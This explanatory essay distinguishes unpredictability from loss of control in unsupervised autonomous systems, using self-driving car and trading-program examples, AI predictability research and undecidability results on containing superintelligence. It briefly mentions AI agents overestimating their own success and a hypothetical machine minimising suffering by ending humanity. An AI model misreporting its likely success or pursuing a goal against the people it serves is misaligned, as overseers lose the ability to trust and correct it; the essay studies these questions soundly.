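# Unpredictability and Loss of Control in Unsupervised Autonomous Systems

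## What the distinction is and where it comes from

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions from information it gathers, without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include a self-driving car and a program that decides which shares to buy and sell for a saver. When nobody is watching such a machine closely enough to step in, the people responsible for it may be unable to predict what it will do (unpredictability) or to stop or redirect it (loss of control). These failures can occur together, but each can also happen without the other, and fixing one may not fix the other. They are easy to confuse because a machine that surprises its owner looks like one the owner can no longer control.

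A self-driving car is taking a passenger home when a ball rolls into the road. The passenger expects the car to brake, as most human drivers would, in case a child runs after the ball. The philosopher David Danks used this case in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2017) to show how badly people guess why a machine acts as it does. The car's software may register only an obstacle, and the car may swerve around the ball without slowing. The passenger has then predicted wrongly but still has control, provided that the car would pull over if they pressed a stop button. On another trip, the car follows its usual route, as the passenger expects, towards a flooded underpass. The passenger sees the water and presses the button, but the car drives on because a wire behind the button has come loose. The passenger has lost control of the car even though it is following the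 route they predicted.

A program that trades a saver's retirement portfolio all day without anyone checking can fail in the same two ways. One morning it sells every bank share in the account and buys copper. Neither the saver nor the firm's staff could have predicted that trade the evening before, yet the saver could undo it in minutes with one instruction to move everything into cash. Under a rule in the contract, which the saver has read, the program sells everything once the account has lost a tenth of its value. When the market drops some weeks later and the loss reaches nine per cent, the saver knows what is about to happen and sends an order to hold, but the program finishes selling before the order arrives.

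### Scherer's two problems

In the law article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the attorney Matthew Scherer (2016) gave driving and investing as examples of complex tasks that machines could already perform "without active human control or even supervision". By then, four American states and the District of Columbia had approved driverless cars for their roads, but almost no court had worked out who should be held responsible for harm that an AI system causes. Scherer asked what makes such machines harder to regulate than earlier dangerous technologies, and he discussed foreseeability and control under separate headings.

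Foreseeability is the legal test of whether a reasonable person would have anticipated a kind of harm. Scherer argues that autonomous machines strain this test because they reach solutions that people would not have thought of, or would have thought of and rejected. Chess programs play moves that violate basic principles of human strategy. Analysis by C-Path, a machine-learning program for studying breast cancer, showed that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide to the patient's prospects than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to common sense and medical opinion. Scherer observes that designers have an economic reason to want such unexpected solutions, so a machine may do something nobody foresaw while working as its makers hoped. The legal problem of a harmed person being unable to recover money because the harm was unforeseeable can therefore arise even when the machine has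 no fault.

Neither example involves any loss of control. The pathologists could have ignored C-Path's finding or switched the program off. As Scherer remarks, a chess program that plays a baffling move is still only playing chess.

The worry about loss of control is that people may be unable to control machines built to act with considerable autonomy. The causes range from a corrupted file to the faster reactions of computers. The saver's order came too late because the computer reacted faster, and foreseeing what the program's rule would do would not have made the order arrive sooner.

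Scherer then divides loss of control by who has lost it. A loss of local control occurs when the people legally responsible for operating and supervising a system can no longer control it. A loss of general control occurs when no human being can. If a thief breaks into the self-driving car's software and steers the car to a warehouse, the loss is only local, because the thief has gained the control that the company running the car has lost. If the software stops accepting commands from anyone, the loss is general, at least until somebody finds another way to stop the car, such as blocking the road. In the portfolio example, an exchange that can suspend trading or cancel orders may still have control after the investment firm has locked itself out.

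Scherer considers a general loss of control by far the greater danger to the public. That is plausible for systems that could do large-scale harm, but it does not hold in every case. A car that coasts to a halt with nobody able to control it is less dangerous than one controlled by a person who wants to run somebody over.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a commentary on the article. The commentary calls the general kind "global" and values the division for a different reason, that it puts little weight on how intelligent the machine is. A program of modest ability can do serious damage once nobody can reach it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from a much broader theory. They hold that AI far below superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) can cause individuals and groups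 to lose some of their control, and that the conditions for this have existed for a long time.

Scherer also argues that even a general loss of control would not necessarily pose a significant public risk, so long as the system's objectives matched those of the public at large. For example, a car that nobody could stop would harm no one if it always took people safely where they wanted to go. But this condition is hard to meet because, as Scherer concedes, human values are nearly impossible to define precisely. Scherer quotes a textbook's example of a machine whose objective is to minimise human suffering, when the surest way to do so is to end the human race.

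The remark offers little comfort for two further reasons. A car with good aims can still have a broken sensor, so the public would also need the machine to be competent. And if people have misjudged the machine's aims and cannot intervene, they cannot correct their mistake. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 that anyone who uses a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire (quoted in Nyholm, 2022, *A new control problem?*).

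### What the terms mean

Autonomy concerns who chooses the actions. Scherer adopts the legal scholar David Vladeck's definition, under which an autonomous machine acts without direct human instruction, based on information it has gathered and analysed itself. The same footnote mentions a stricter definition from Scherer's own blog, the ability to operate free from human direction, monitoring and control. The stricter definition is awkward here because it makes every autonomous system uncontrolled by definition, whereas we can only find out whether anyone can control a particular car by examining the car.

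Danks instead makes surprise part of the definition of autonomy. According to Danks, the many definitions of autonomy share the idea that autonomous systems make substantive decisions and plans of their own and can therefore act differently than expected. A system that always did what was expected would be merely automatic. Danks's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which won a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human player would have made. This view is partly right, because autonomy makes surprises more likely, and people often use autonomous machines to get answers they could not have worked out themselves. But it seems better to leave surprise out of the definition. Danks also grants that a self-driving car placed repeatedly in the same surroundings should behave similarly each time, and such a car still chooses its own actions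 based on what its sensors detect.

A system is unsupervised if it operates with no person watching closely enough to intervene in time. The last two words carry a good deal of the meaning. A manager who reads through the trades every evening is supervising a fund that buys and sells once a month. The same manager, with the same habit, is not supervising a program that trades every second. A car with an alert test driver behind the wheel is autonomous and supervised, while a dishwasher running overnight is unsupervised and not autonomous. (The term has no connection with "unsupervised learning", a way of training software on data that nobody has labelled.)

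Unpredictability is the inability of a given observer to say in advance, to a given level of detail, what a system will do. Calling a machine unpredictable therefore makes little sense without specifying the observer and the level of detail. An engineer with a copy of a self-driving car's software and a good simulation of the road may be able to predict each turn of the wheel. A pedestrian at the kerb can't do that, but can say with some confidence that the car will stay on the road and stop at the red light. Both may be unable to predict which of two equally fast routes the car will take tomorrow.

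Two kinds of prediction, which differ in level of detail, come up often enough to need names. Behaviour prediction means foreseeing the particular actions a system takes, while outcome prediction means foreseeing only whether the result will be good or bad. The saver may be right to expect a modest gain by the end of the year without knowing which shares the program will hold in March. Conversely, someone who knows all the program's rules can list its trades for a given series of prices but have no view on whether those trades will make money.

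Knowing what a machine will do is also different from knowing why. Danks's trust in a computer comes from knowing how it will function, including when it will break down, and doesn't require knowing the reasons. Danks's trust in a spouse, who sometimes does surprising things, comes from knowing the beliefs and values behind those actions. People tend to apply this second kind of trust to a self-driving car and get it wrong, as the passenger did with the ball, because the car has no human beliefs to infer.

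Control is the ability of a person or organization to act on a system so that it enters states they want or stays out of states they don't want. Control too is relative to a person and a goal. The passenger in the self-driving car can choose the destination and perhaps stop the car, but cannot choose the lane. The company can ground the whole fleet, but may be unable to make one particular car turn left. The saver controls how much money is in the account, but not the next trade. Whether "humans" control the car is therefore several questions, which may have different answers.

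Chin and colleagues also say that control depends on who has it and at what level. They complain that writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom say what control is. They define being in control as being able to choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and then achieve them reliably. Everyone wants the sun to rise tomorrow, but nobody controls it, because it will rise whatever anyone does. A person who wins the lottery without cheating has achieved a goal but has not controlled the draw, because nobody can reliably win that way.

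Their definition is wider than control over a machine. They ultimately care whether people can get the things that matter to them, such as food and shelter, and they allow that humanity might keep control of those things without directly controlling AI systems. Scherer's well-meaning runaway machine would fit this description, since it would be out of control in the narrower sense but the public might still be getting what it wanted.

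### Forecasts and interventions

One can try to predict what a machine will do if everybody leaves it alone, or how it will respond if somebody intervenes by braking, cutting a trading position or shutting it down. Someone who is good at making one kind of prediction may not be good at making the other.

An analyst who has studied the portfolio program for a year might notice that it buys oil shares most Mondays, and forecast Monday's trades rather well. The analyst may still have no idea what would happen if the firm halved the program's borrowing limit. The Monday purchases might shrink by half or stop. The firm's risk manager might be unable to predict any of Monday's trades, but has some control that the analyst lacks, because the manager is quite sure that withdrawing half the money will leave the program with half as much to lose.

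John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave a precise version of the idea behind this in a draft review of two books by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. McCarthy (1988), *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI*, explains the word "can" using connected automata, simple machines that change state according to the signals they receive. Automaton 1 can bring automaton 3 into state 7 by time 10, but won't, if some sequence of signals from automaton 1 would have that effect but the sequence it will actually send does not. One can check this by disconnecting the outputs of automaton 1, feeding in chosen signals from outside, and seeing which states automaton 3 can reach.

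Let *F*(*s*, *u*) be the state a machine ends up in when it starts from state *s* and receives the signals *u*. Forecasting what the machine will do if left alone means predicting *F*(*s*, *u*₀), where *u*₀ is the signals it will in fact receive. Saying that somebody can bring it to a state *g* means that *F*(*s*, *u*) = *g* for some *u*. This does not depend on *u*₀, so one can establish it without knowing what the machine would do if left alone. McCarthy valued this for robots because a robot that works out its options this way does not have to predict its own actions first.

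Control requires more than this definition does, however. Every safe has a combination that opens it, so in McCarthy's sense a burglar who has never seen the combination "can" open the door. To control something, the controller must also know enough to choose a *u* that works. If the controller does not know the starting state, then either one sequence of signals must succeed from every state the machine might be in, or the controller must watch and adjust along the way. McCarthy notes that the problem becomes more complicated for a set of starting states. Control therefore requires some prediction of how the machine will respond to signals, but only as precise as the goal requires. The saver who wants to be out of the market altogether only needs to know that the instruction to sell works.

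Since prediction and control are separate abilities, a person may have both with respect to a given thing, or neither, or one alone.

| | The person can control it | The person cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **The person can predict it** | A kettle: it heats when its owner switches it on and stops when its owner switches it off | The tide: a bather can look up the time of high water and cannot delay it |
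| **The person cannot predict it** | A dog on a short lead: the walker cannot say which way it will pull next but can keep it out of the road | An untied balloon: a child lets go of it and can neither guess its path across the room nor steer it |

Where each entry belongs depends on the person and the goal. A trainer who knows the dog well might predict its next lunge, and a walker who wants it to sit still may have no control over it. The car heading for the flooded underpass is in the same category as the tide, and the program that bought copper is in the same category as the dog.

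### Dennett and Nyholm on control

Two philosophical accounts of control lead to different conclusions about the copper trade. The simpler one is Dennett's, from *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. On this account, a controller can put a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants. Only normal states count, so a car's inability to fly is not a loss of control. A passenger whose only working button makes the car go faster can affect the car but has very little control over it, because the passenger can't bring it to rest.

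In a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) uses a different contrast, between remote control and ballistic trajectories, to show that causing something is not the same as controlling it. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, and may have calculated the spot in advance, but cannot steer the shell once it has left the barrel. The pilot of a remotely controlled aircraft can keep correcting its course until it lands. Even so, the gunner may well predict the landing spot more accurately than the pilot.

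Dennett treats foresight as a means of control but does not include it in his definition. In the lecture, he describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and argues that people need to keep their thinking private to protect this ability from those who would turn them into puppets. Knowing in detail how someone makes decisions makes it easier to manipulate them. Dennett adds that many people have exaggerated this sensible wish for privacy into a wish for absolute unpredictability, which the kind of free will worth wanting does not require.

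Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, treats control as a matter of degree along several dimensions. It can be more or less direct: a driver turns the wheel, whereas a person with a chauffeur asks the chauffeur to turn. It can be more or less robust, as when a skilled driver keeps hold of the car in bad weather and a poor driver manages only on a dry road. Beyond that, Nyholm lists five aspects that writers on control have picked out:

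- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions
- whether one understands it, and in how much detail
- whether one can monitor it
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily
- whether one can change, update or stop it

Different people may hold different items on the list. With a self-driving car, engineers may understand the software, staff in a distant office may monitor the car, and the passenger may have the stop button. Each then has a small share of control, and possibly nobody has enough to prevent an accident.

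On the morning after the copper trade, the saver is baffled but can still move everything into cash. For Dennett, the saver has lost no control as long as the account will still go into whichever state the saver wants. For Nyholm, the saver has less control than before, because understanding is one dimension of control. Understanding differs from prediction, as Danks's surprising but well-understood spouse shows, but people who lack one often lack the other, so on Nyholm's list an unpredictable machine will usually count as partly uncontrolled by definition. Dennett's view is therefore more useful for asking whether unpredictability leads to loss of control, because it leaves that question open to evidence. Nyholm's list is better for working out exactly what control somebody has lost. On the way to the flooded underpass, for example, the passenger could monitor the car and knew where it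 was heading, but the car no longer followed instructions and the passenger could not intervene or stop it.

More broadly, Nyholm disputes the assumption that control is always good and losing it always bad. The value of control depends largely on who is controlling whom or what. People widely consider self-control valuable in itself, but they usually consider control over another adult, with slavery as the extreme, bad in itself. Nyholm also suggests that there is something distasteful about wanting complete control even over a robot made to resemble a person, because of what that control represents.

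For cars and portfolios, the more practical objection is one Nyholm takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If a self-driving car directly followed every spoken order, a passenger on a highway could tell it to stop, and it would stop in the middle of the traffic and cause a major crash. The passenger would have been safer with less direct control, in a car that first pulled over to the side of the road.

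## Why autonomous systems become hard to predict

There are several possible reasons why the saver did not see the copper trade coming. The program may have compared more portfolios than a person could in a lifetime, changed its own rules after months of trading, or picked at random between two metals that looked equally good. The saver cannot tell from the account statement which of these happened, but they call for different remedies. More data or testing would remove some of the surprise, some would disappear only for an observer with better access to the program, and some would remain whatever anyone did.

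### Wide search

A person short of time considers a few options and settles for one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". A computer can examine far more options in the same time. Scherer attributes the strange moves of chess programs to this difference and calls their apparent creativity an illusion. He also quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who adds that a chess program is not limited by preconceptions about the right way to play. In a game as small as Connect Four, a program may find the best possible move, whether or not a person would have considered it.

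Pathologists grade breast tumours on three features of the cancer cells, using a scheme that goes back to 1928. C-Path, the cancer program, measured 6,642 features of each patient's tissue, covering both the cancer cells and the stroma, the supportive tissue around them (Beck, Sangoi and colleagues, 2011, *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*). The researchers used data from 248 Dutch patients to fit a model that estimated whether a patient would survive for five years, then tested it on 286 patients from Vancouver. In both groups, the patients it classed as high-risk survived less well. Eleven features contributed robustly to the model, and three of them described the stroma.

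The stroma's value as the better guide was less surprising than Scherer's account suggests. Beck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the stroma already carried some information about a patient's prospects. Nobody could have predicted which few of the 6,642 measurements would matter most, but only the search was unpredictable in this way. The finished model converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, so anyone who has the weights can calculate its exact output for a new image.

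More testing helps only a little with this source of surprise. A thousand practice games would show how often a chess program wins, but not which move it will make in a new position. Someone with a copy of the program and enough computing power can find the move by running the copy on the same position. But the copy has to do the same work as the original, so they can learn the move in advance only if they have a faster computer or start earlier.

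### Learning after release

A program that keeps adjusting itself in use is no longer the program that engineers tested. Scherer points out that its behaviour depends partly on what it experiences after release, which its designers can neither control nor predict. Two copies of a portfolio program, one started in a boom and the other in a crash, might trade quite differently a year later. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, describe another hazard called catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new patterns suddenly wipes out what a model had learned before. A car that spent the winter adapting to snow might then drive worse on dry roads.

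Testing before release does little to make a system predictable if it keeps learning in use. Repeating the tests after every change helps, as does keeping a close record of what each copy has been through. A manufacturer can also remove this source of unpredictability by freezing the software. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report a preliminary consensus among vehicle regulators that cars should not keep learning in use, and therefore think it more realistic to focus on the unpredictability of systems that have stopped learning, which can be considerable.

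### Small changes in input

Training fits a mathematical function to a set of examples. Where examples are scarce, very little keeps the function accurate. Even where they are plentiful, the function may fit them too closely and vary wildly between them, a fault called overfitting. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that in both cases, a change in the input too small for a person to notice can abruptly change the output. A slightly different angle of sunlight on a road sign might be enough. Some models also retain an internal state between inputs, so they may respond differently to the same sign the second time.

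More data helps where training examples are sparse, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Covering every combination of ten values per variable takes a thousand examples for three variables and ten billion for ten, and a camera image has many thousands of variables. Testing can't cover every combination either, so it will find some failures and miss others. An observer with a copy of the software could compute its response to any given image, but to predict tomorrow's response they would need to know every pixel of tomorrow's image.

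### Random sampling

Many programs that write text draw each word at random from a list of likely candidates, so the same request can produce different answers. Someone with a long record of past answers can see how often each kind occurs, but can't predict from it which kind will come next.

An observer with more access can predict the output better, because computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. The designer can also make the program always choose the most likely word, though *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents with this setting still varied from run to run.

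### Interaction with other agents

Some behaviour appears only when automated systems interact. For example, one trading program might buy whatever has just risen in price while another sells it. An analyst could predict either program alone from a list of prices, but in the same market each changes the prices the other responds to, and the result may depend on which order arrives first. Only testing the programs together would reveal this, and the test would have to be repeated whenever either owner changed their program's rules.

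People can also make a forecast wrong by acting on it. If traders learn that a program buys oil shares on Mondays, they will buy shares on Friday to sell to it, and the higher price on Monday may stop the program from buying. More data on the program's past purchases would not help, because the traders have changed the conditions that produced the pattern.

Other agents can also make a system's behaviour easier to predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that competition among independent agents would make some of their behaviour predictable from economic rationality, even if they were far more intelligent than people. For example, we can expect that two rival programs won't keep paying twice the market price for copper, even if we don't know how they work.

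### Opacity

Engineers who have a trained model's code, its data and every number inside it may still be unable to see how these combine into a decision. This opacity depends on both the model and the observer, and even a model that follows fixed rules exactly can be opaque to everyone. Of the causes of unpredictability, opacity is therefore the one that a better observer ought to reduce most.

Explanations do not necessarily help ordinary users predict what a system will do. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people predict the outputs of a program that judges the sentiment of a text. The researchers varied whether the program gave explanations and how much randomness it contained. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was, but not how often they predicted it correctly. Extra randomness made their predictions worse without making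 the program feel less predictable. Still, people who felt the program was more predictable did tend to predict its outputs better.

*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that those who could help foresee it, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. Similarly, drivers have every reason to want to know how their cars will fail but cannot find out themselves, and the carmaker, which can, may prefer not to look.

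### Foreseeing the result without the moves

A weak chess player cannot predict a strong engine's next move, but can predict with great confidence who will win. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, notes that much the same was true for the developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself board games. They did not know which move their program would choose on a given turn, but they expected it to try to win, and it won. Because the program was so good, its developers could predict the result but not the moves that led to it.

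This kind of forecast depends on knowing the engine's skill and goal, that its opponent is much weaker, and that the rules settle what counts as a win. If the opponent were an equally strong engine, the forecaster could not predict a win. Yampolskiy observes that outside games, people often know a system's goal only in abstract terms, and that most ways to reach any goal have bad side effects. For example, a saver may correctly predict that an investment program will earn five per cent this year without knowing that it will borrow heavily to do so and come within a day of ruin.

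Outcomes can also be hard to predict for simple, transparent software whose behaviour is trivial to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, gives the example of a program that puts the same label on everything. A spam filter that marks every message as harmless would be such a program. Anyone can predict what it will do with the next message, but to predict whether it will be right, they must work out for themselves whether the message is spam.

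### Six cars with the same average

The paper measures outcome prediction by asking how well the best available forecaster could do. Its basic formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*(*i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)]

Here *i* is a task, such as a journey, *s* is the system and *u* is the user. The forecaster *p̂* gives a probability that the result will be good, and *v* is the actual result, 1 for good and 0 for bad. *S* is a penalty for being wrong, such as the Brier score, (*p̂* − *v*)². E averages the penalty over the journeys people take, and "min" selects the forecaster with the lowest average from a chosen family limited by a budget of data, computing power or complexity. *Q* is the system's unpredictability, so lower is better.

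The same car can have a high *Q* for one family of forecasters and a low one for another. If nothing happens by chance and the family contains every possible computation, *Q* is zero. Chance sets a minimum average penalty for any forecaster. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads on every toss, and its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

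*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies this to six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. Each has an expected validity of 62.5 per cent, which can be read as the share of trips that go well. A forecaster who knew only this average would give every trip a 0.625 probability of going well, and the average penalty would be about 0.234 for each system.

The cars differ in how far a forecaster can improve on that. A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and B's depend on the fog. If A completed every trip on the straightest five-eighths of roads and failed on all the others, a forecaster who looked only at the map could bring *Q* close to zero. C and D need a forecaster who considers both fog and bends. For E and F, even both together hardly help, and it is unclear whether their failures have any pattern. Perhaps E fails when the sun is low, in which case someone who recorded the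 sun's height could predict its failures as well as A's. Otherwise its passengers cannot tell beforehand whether a trip will fail.

Unlike the passenger in E, the passenger in A can therefore know when to stay at home. The paper calls the conditions under which a system will predictably work well its "validity envelope". A's envelope consists of straight roads, while E may have no envelope at all if a passenger requires a nine-in-ten chance of arriving.

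A low *Q* does not make a system good, because a car that crashes on every trip has a *Q* of zero. The paper therefore looks for a balance between *Q* and validity, although it also says that predictability should take priority over performance. If the cars' averages are equal, the case for A is strong unless the passenger cannot avoid winding roads. If the averages differ, the choice depends on how serious a failure would be. For example, a seventh car might complete 99 per cent of its trips and fail unforeseeably on the rest. Most people would sensibly choose it over A if failing meant arriving late, but they would do better to take A and keep to straight roads if failing meant a fatal crash.

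### Forecasting where AI systems succeed

One practical way to predict a system's failures is to train a second program, an "assessor", on a record of where the system has succeeded and failed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 experiment by Zhou and colleagues with four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, which had to put messy data into a standard format. Their assessor estimated the chance of success on each task beforehand and rejected tasks where it was below one per cent. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly better, but measuring it required running GPT-3 first.

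An assessor learns from tasks that resemble the next one. For less familiar tasks, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring a system's separate abilities and comparing them with what a job requires. Some evidence suggests that a few well-chosen features can make forecasts much more accurate. In a contest where AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena, researchers forecast success from the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.154 (lower is better), compared with 0.248 for a forecast based on the overall success rate.

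AI agents that work through long tasks are harder to predict, because two runs of the same agent on the same task may end differently. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that one recent predictor, given the full record of each run, ranked a random success above a random failure about 94 per cent of the time on a customer-service test and 80 per cent on software tasks. But a predictor can score well just by recognising hard tasks. The paper therefore compares good and bad runs by the same model on the same task to measure how much of this predictive skill remains.

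*Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents doing long research tasks and concluded that signals such as their stated confidence, the probability of their words and the consistency of their answers cannot predict failure early in a run. This is a serious limitation for an unsupervised agent, which may already have taken an action such as sending money by the time its confidence drops.

People also can't rely on an agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked models to estimate the chances of success of agents built on the same model, and found the estimates too high. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing and got more mixed results. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, which means that agents claiming 80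 per cent confidence are right closer to 80 per cent of the time. The ability to tell successes from failures improved on a customer-service test but not on a test of general assistance, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An agent can be well calibrated and still unable to tell successes from failures, just as a forecaster who says 62.5 per cent before every car trip can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to stay at home.

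### Yampolskiy's proof

Some writers hold that part of the difficulty is permanent. Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can fully predict a system smarter than any human, even knowing its final goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could make such predictions.

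This seems right about a chess player with only a board, since someone who could foresee every move of the best engine would play as well as the engine. But a person who cannot predict every decision may still be able to predict most of them. Even a beginner can often see that an engine is about to recapture a queen.

Someone who can predict a system's decisions is also not necessarily as smart as the system. A schoolchild with the answer key can predict a mathematician's exam answers without being any good at mathematics, and an engineer can predict a program's decisions by running a second copy on a faster computer. The proof therefore applies only to people who must rely on their own thinking. It also does not apply to the car that swerved around the ball, because the car was no smarter than its passenger.

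Yampolskiy claims only that "precise and consistent" prediction of specific actions is impossible, and grants that statistical prediction can still do better than guessing. He also cites Vinge's Principle, which says that people designing an agent smarter than themselves must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Deep Blue's developers, for example, approved its design without knowing exactly which moves it would play. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability rules out completely safe AI forever needs further argument, because a program can make unforeseeable moves and, as Scherer remarked, still be only playing chess.

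### What no general procedure can decide

Other results apply to programs of any intelligence. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a saboteur, who could take any checker that supposedly tells good programs from bad ones and write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then does the opposite of the verdict.

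In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to harm. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* stops. A procedure that could always determine whether a program will cause harm could therefore also determine whether any *T* stops on any *I*, which Turing showed to be impossible.

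These theorems rule out a single procedure that always finishes and is right about every program. They do not show that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that only prints zeros, for example, is easy to predict. Yampolskiy's own *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states that the harm proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them all. When the paper came out, no one had been able to prove whether about forty programs with only five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The theorem still holds, but people can continue to decide cases one at a time.

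The theorems also do not rule out statistical prediction. An insurer can estimate how often a car will crash in dry weather from its past record, given some reason to think that next year's trips will resemble last year's. This does not require a procedure that is right about every program. Coarse forecasts can work even where detailed ones are infeasible. Yampolskiy cites research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to learn the detailed future is to run every step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduced the large-scale behaviour.

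Engineers can also choose programs they can check. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argue that it could not help with a superintelligence, which would need a general programming language and take the state of the world as input. That may be true of the machine they imagine, which they assume can simulate any computation. A portfolio program need not have that ability, and a program written in a general language can still be very simple.

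Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does this, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. In principle, someone could check it by trying every input, but even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Placing the network in a loop, as the makers of AI agents do, removes the guarantee that it will stop, but a limit on the number of repetitions restores it. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, being able to check a system does not make it good, and somebody still has to define what counts as acceptable.

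Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this escape is too narrow for a general AI. He agrees that one fixed, finite system is decidable, though the check may take impossibly long. But he argues that no procedure covers all finite systems, and that none can tell in general whether a safe system will remain safe after rewriting itself. Lasting safety certificates are therefore possible only for systems that have stopped changing, which he classes as narrow. That classification depends on his definition of generality, since a model can be useful for a great many tasks with its software frozen. The maker of a car or a portfolio program can choose not to let it rewrite itself, which leaves one fixed program to check, although that check may still take impossibly long.

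## How control over an autonomous system is lost

People can lose control of a program even after predicting everything it will do. For example, a self-driving car's software may pass every check, but the wire behind its stop button may still come loose. Scherer lists malfunctions, security breaches, computers reacting faster than people, and flawed programming as possible causes of a loss of control.

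A malfunction may be a corrupted file or, like the loose wire, physical damage. It can take away control even while the machine still accepts commands, as when a car with a cracked camera hits a parked van while obeying an order to pull over. A security breach can happen without a malfunction. A thief with the right password can steer a car that is working as designed.

People can lose control of a system that has neither malfunctioned nor been hacked, because it acts too fast for them to intervene. Scherer points out that computers could already trade shares on a scale of nanoseconds, which left people no chance to step in. It may at least be possible to reverse those trades afterwards, unlike a car crash.

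Scherer is most interested in flawed programming, because it may make a loss of control "the direct but unintended consequence of a conscious design choice". For example, engineers who worry about passengers stopping in fast traffic might make the stop button work only below 80 kilometres an hour. If a fault holds the car at 90, the passenger cannot stop it, even though the button works as designed.

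Scherer adds that control may be hard to regain from a machine that learns and adapts. If a trading program that never changes goes wrong, the firm running it can reload the original settings. If the program has learned from a year of trading, the firm must either discard what it learned or find out which part of it caused the trouble.

These four causes are only examples. Control can also be lost when a car in full working order slides on ice, or when a fund's owners cannot agree on what to tell the program.

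### Four requirements for control

Chin and colleagues argue that if control means setting realistic goals and reliably achieving them, people lose some control whenever one of its four requirements fails.

People must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. A parliament too deadlocked to pass any bill has lost this ability. Two siblings who inherit a portfolio program can lose it too, if they must agree on every new instruction. If they stop speaking, the program will keep following their late mother's plan, even though it would switch to a new one immediately. Failing to change a small goal can also ruin a larger one. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a tourist finds the road to the airport blocked. The tourist could take another road or book a later flight, but will lose the whole holiday by insisting on the planned route.

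People also need a working control loop, in which they or their equipment sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. The loop has to repeat because each intervention changes the situation. Chin and colleagues give real accidents in which each part of a loop failed:

- **Sensing:** On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors. The unreliable readings led eventually to a complete loss of control of the aircraft.
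- **Deciding:** Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had identified the risk that a rubber seal would fail in cold weather. Managers under schedule pressure launched it anyway.
- **Intervening:** At the 1994 San Marino Grand Prix, the steering column of Ayrton Senna's car broke. Senna could no longer steer and died in the crash.

Control also requires variety, meaning a range of responses wide and strong enough to deal with whatever happens. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard. The responses must also be available at the right time. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so it had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours.

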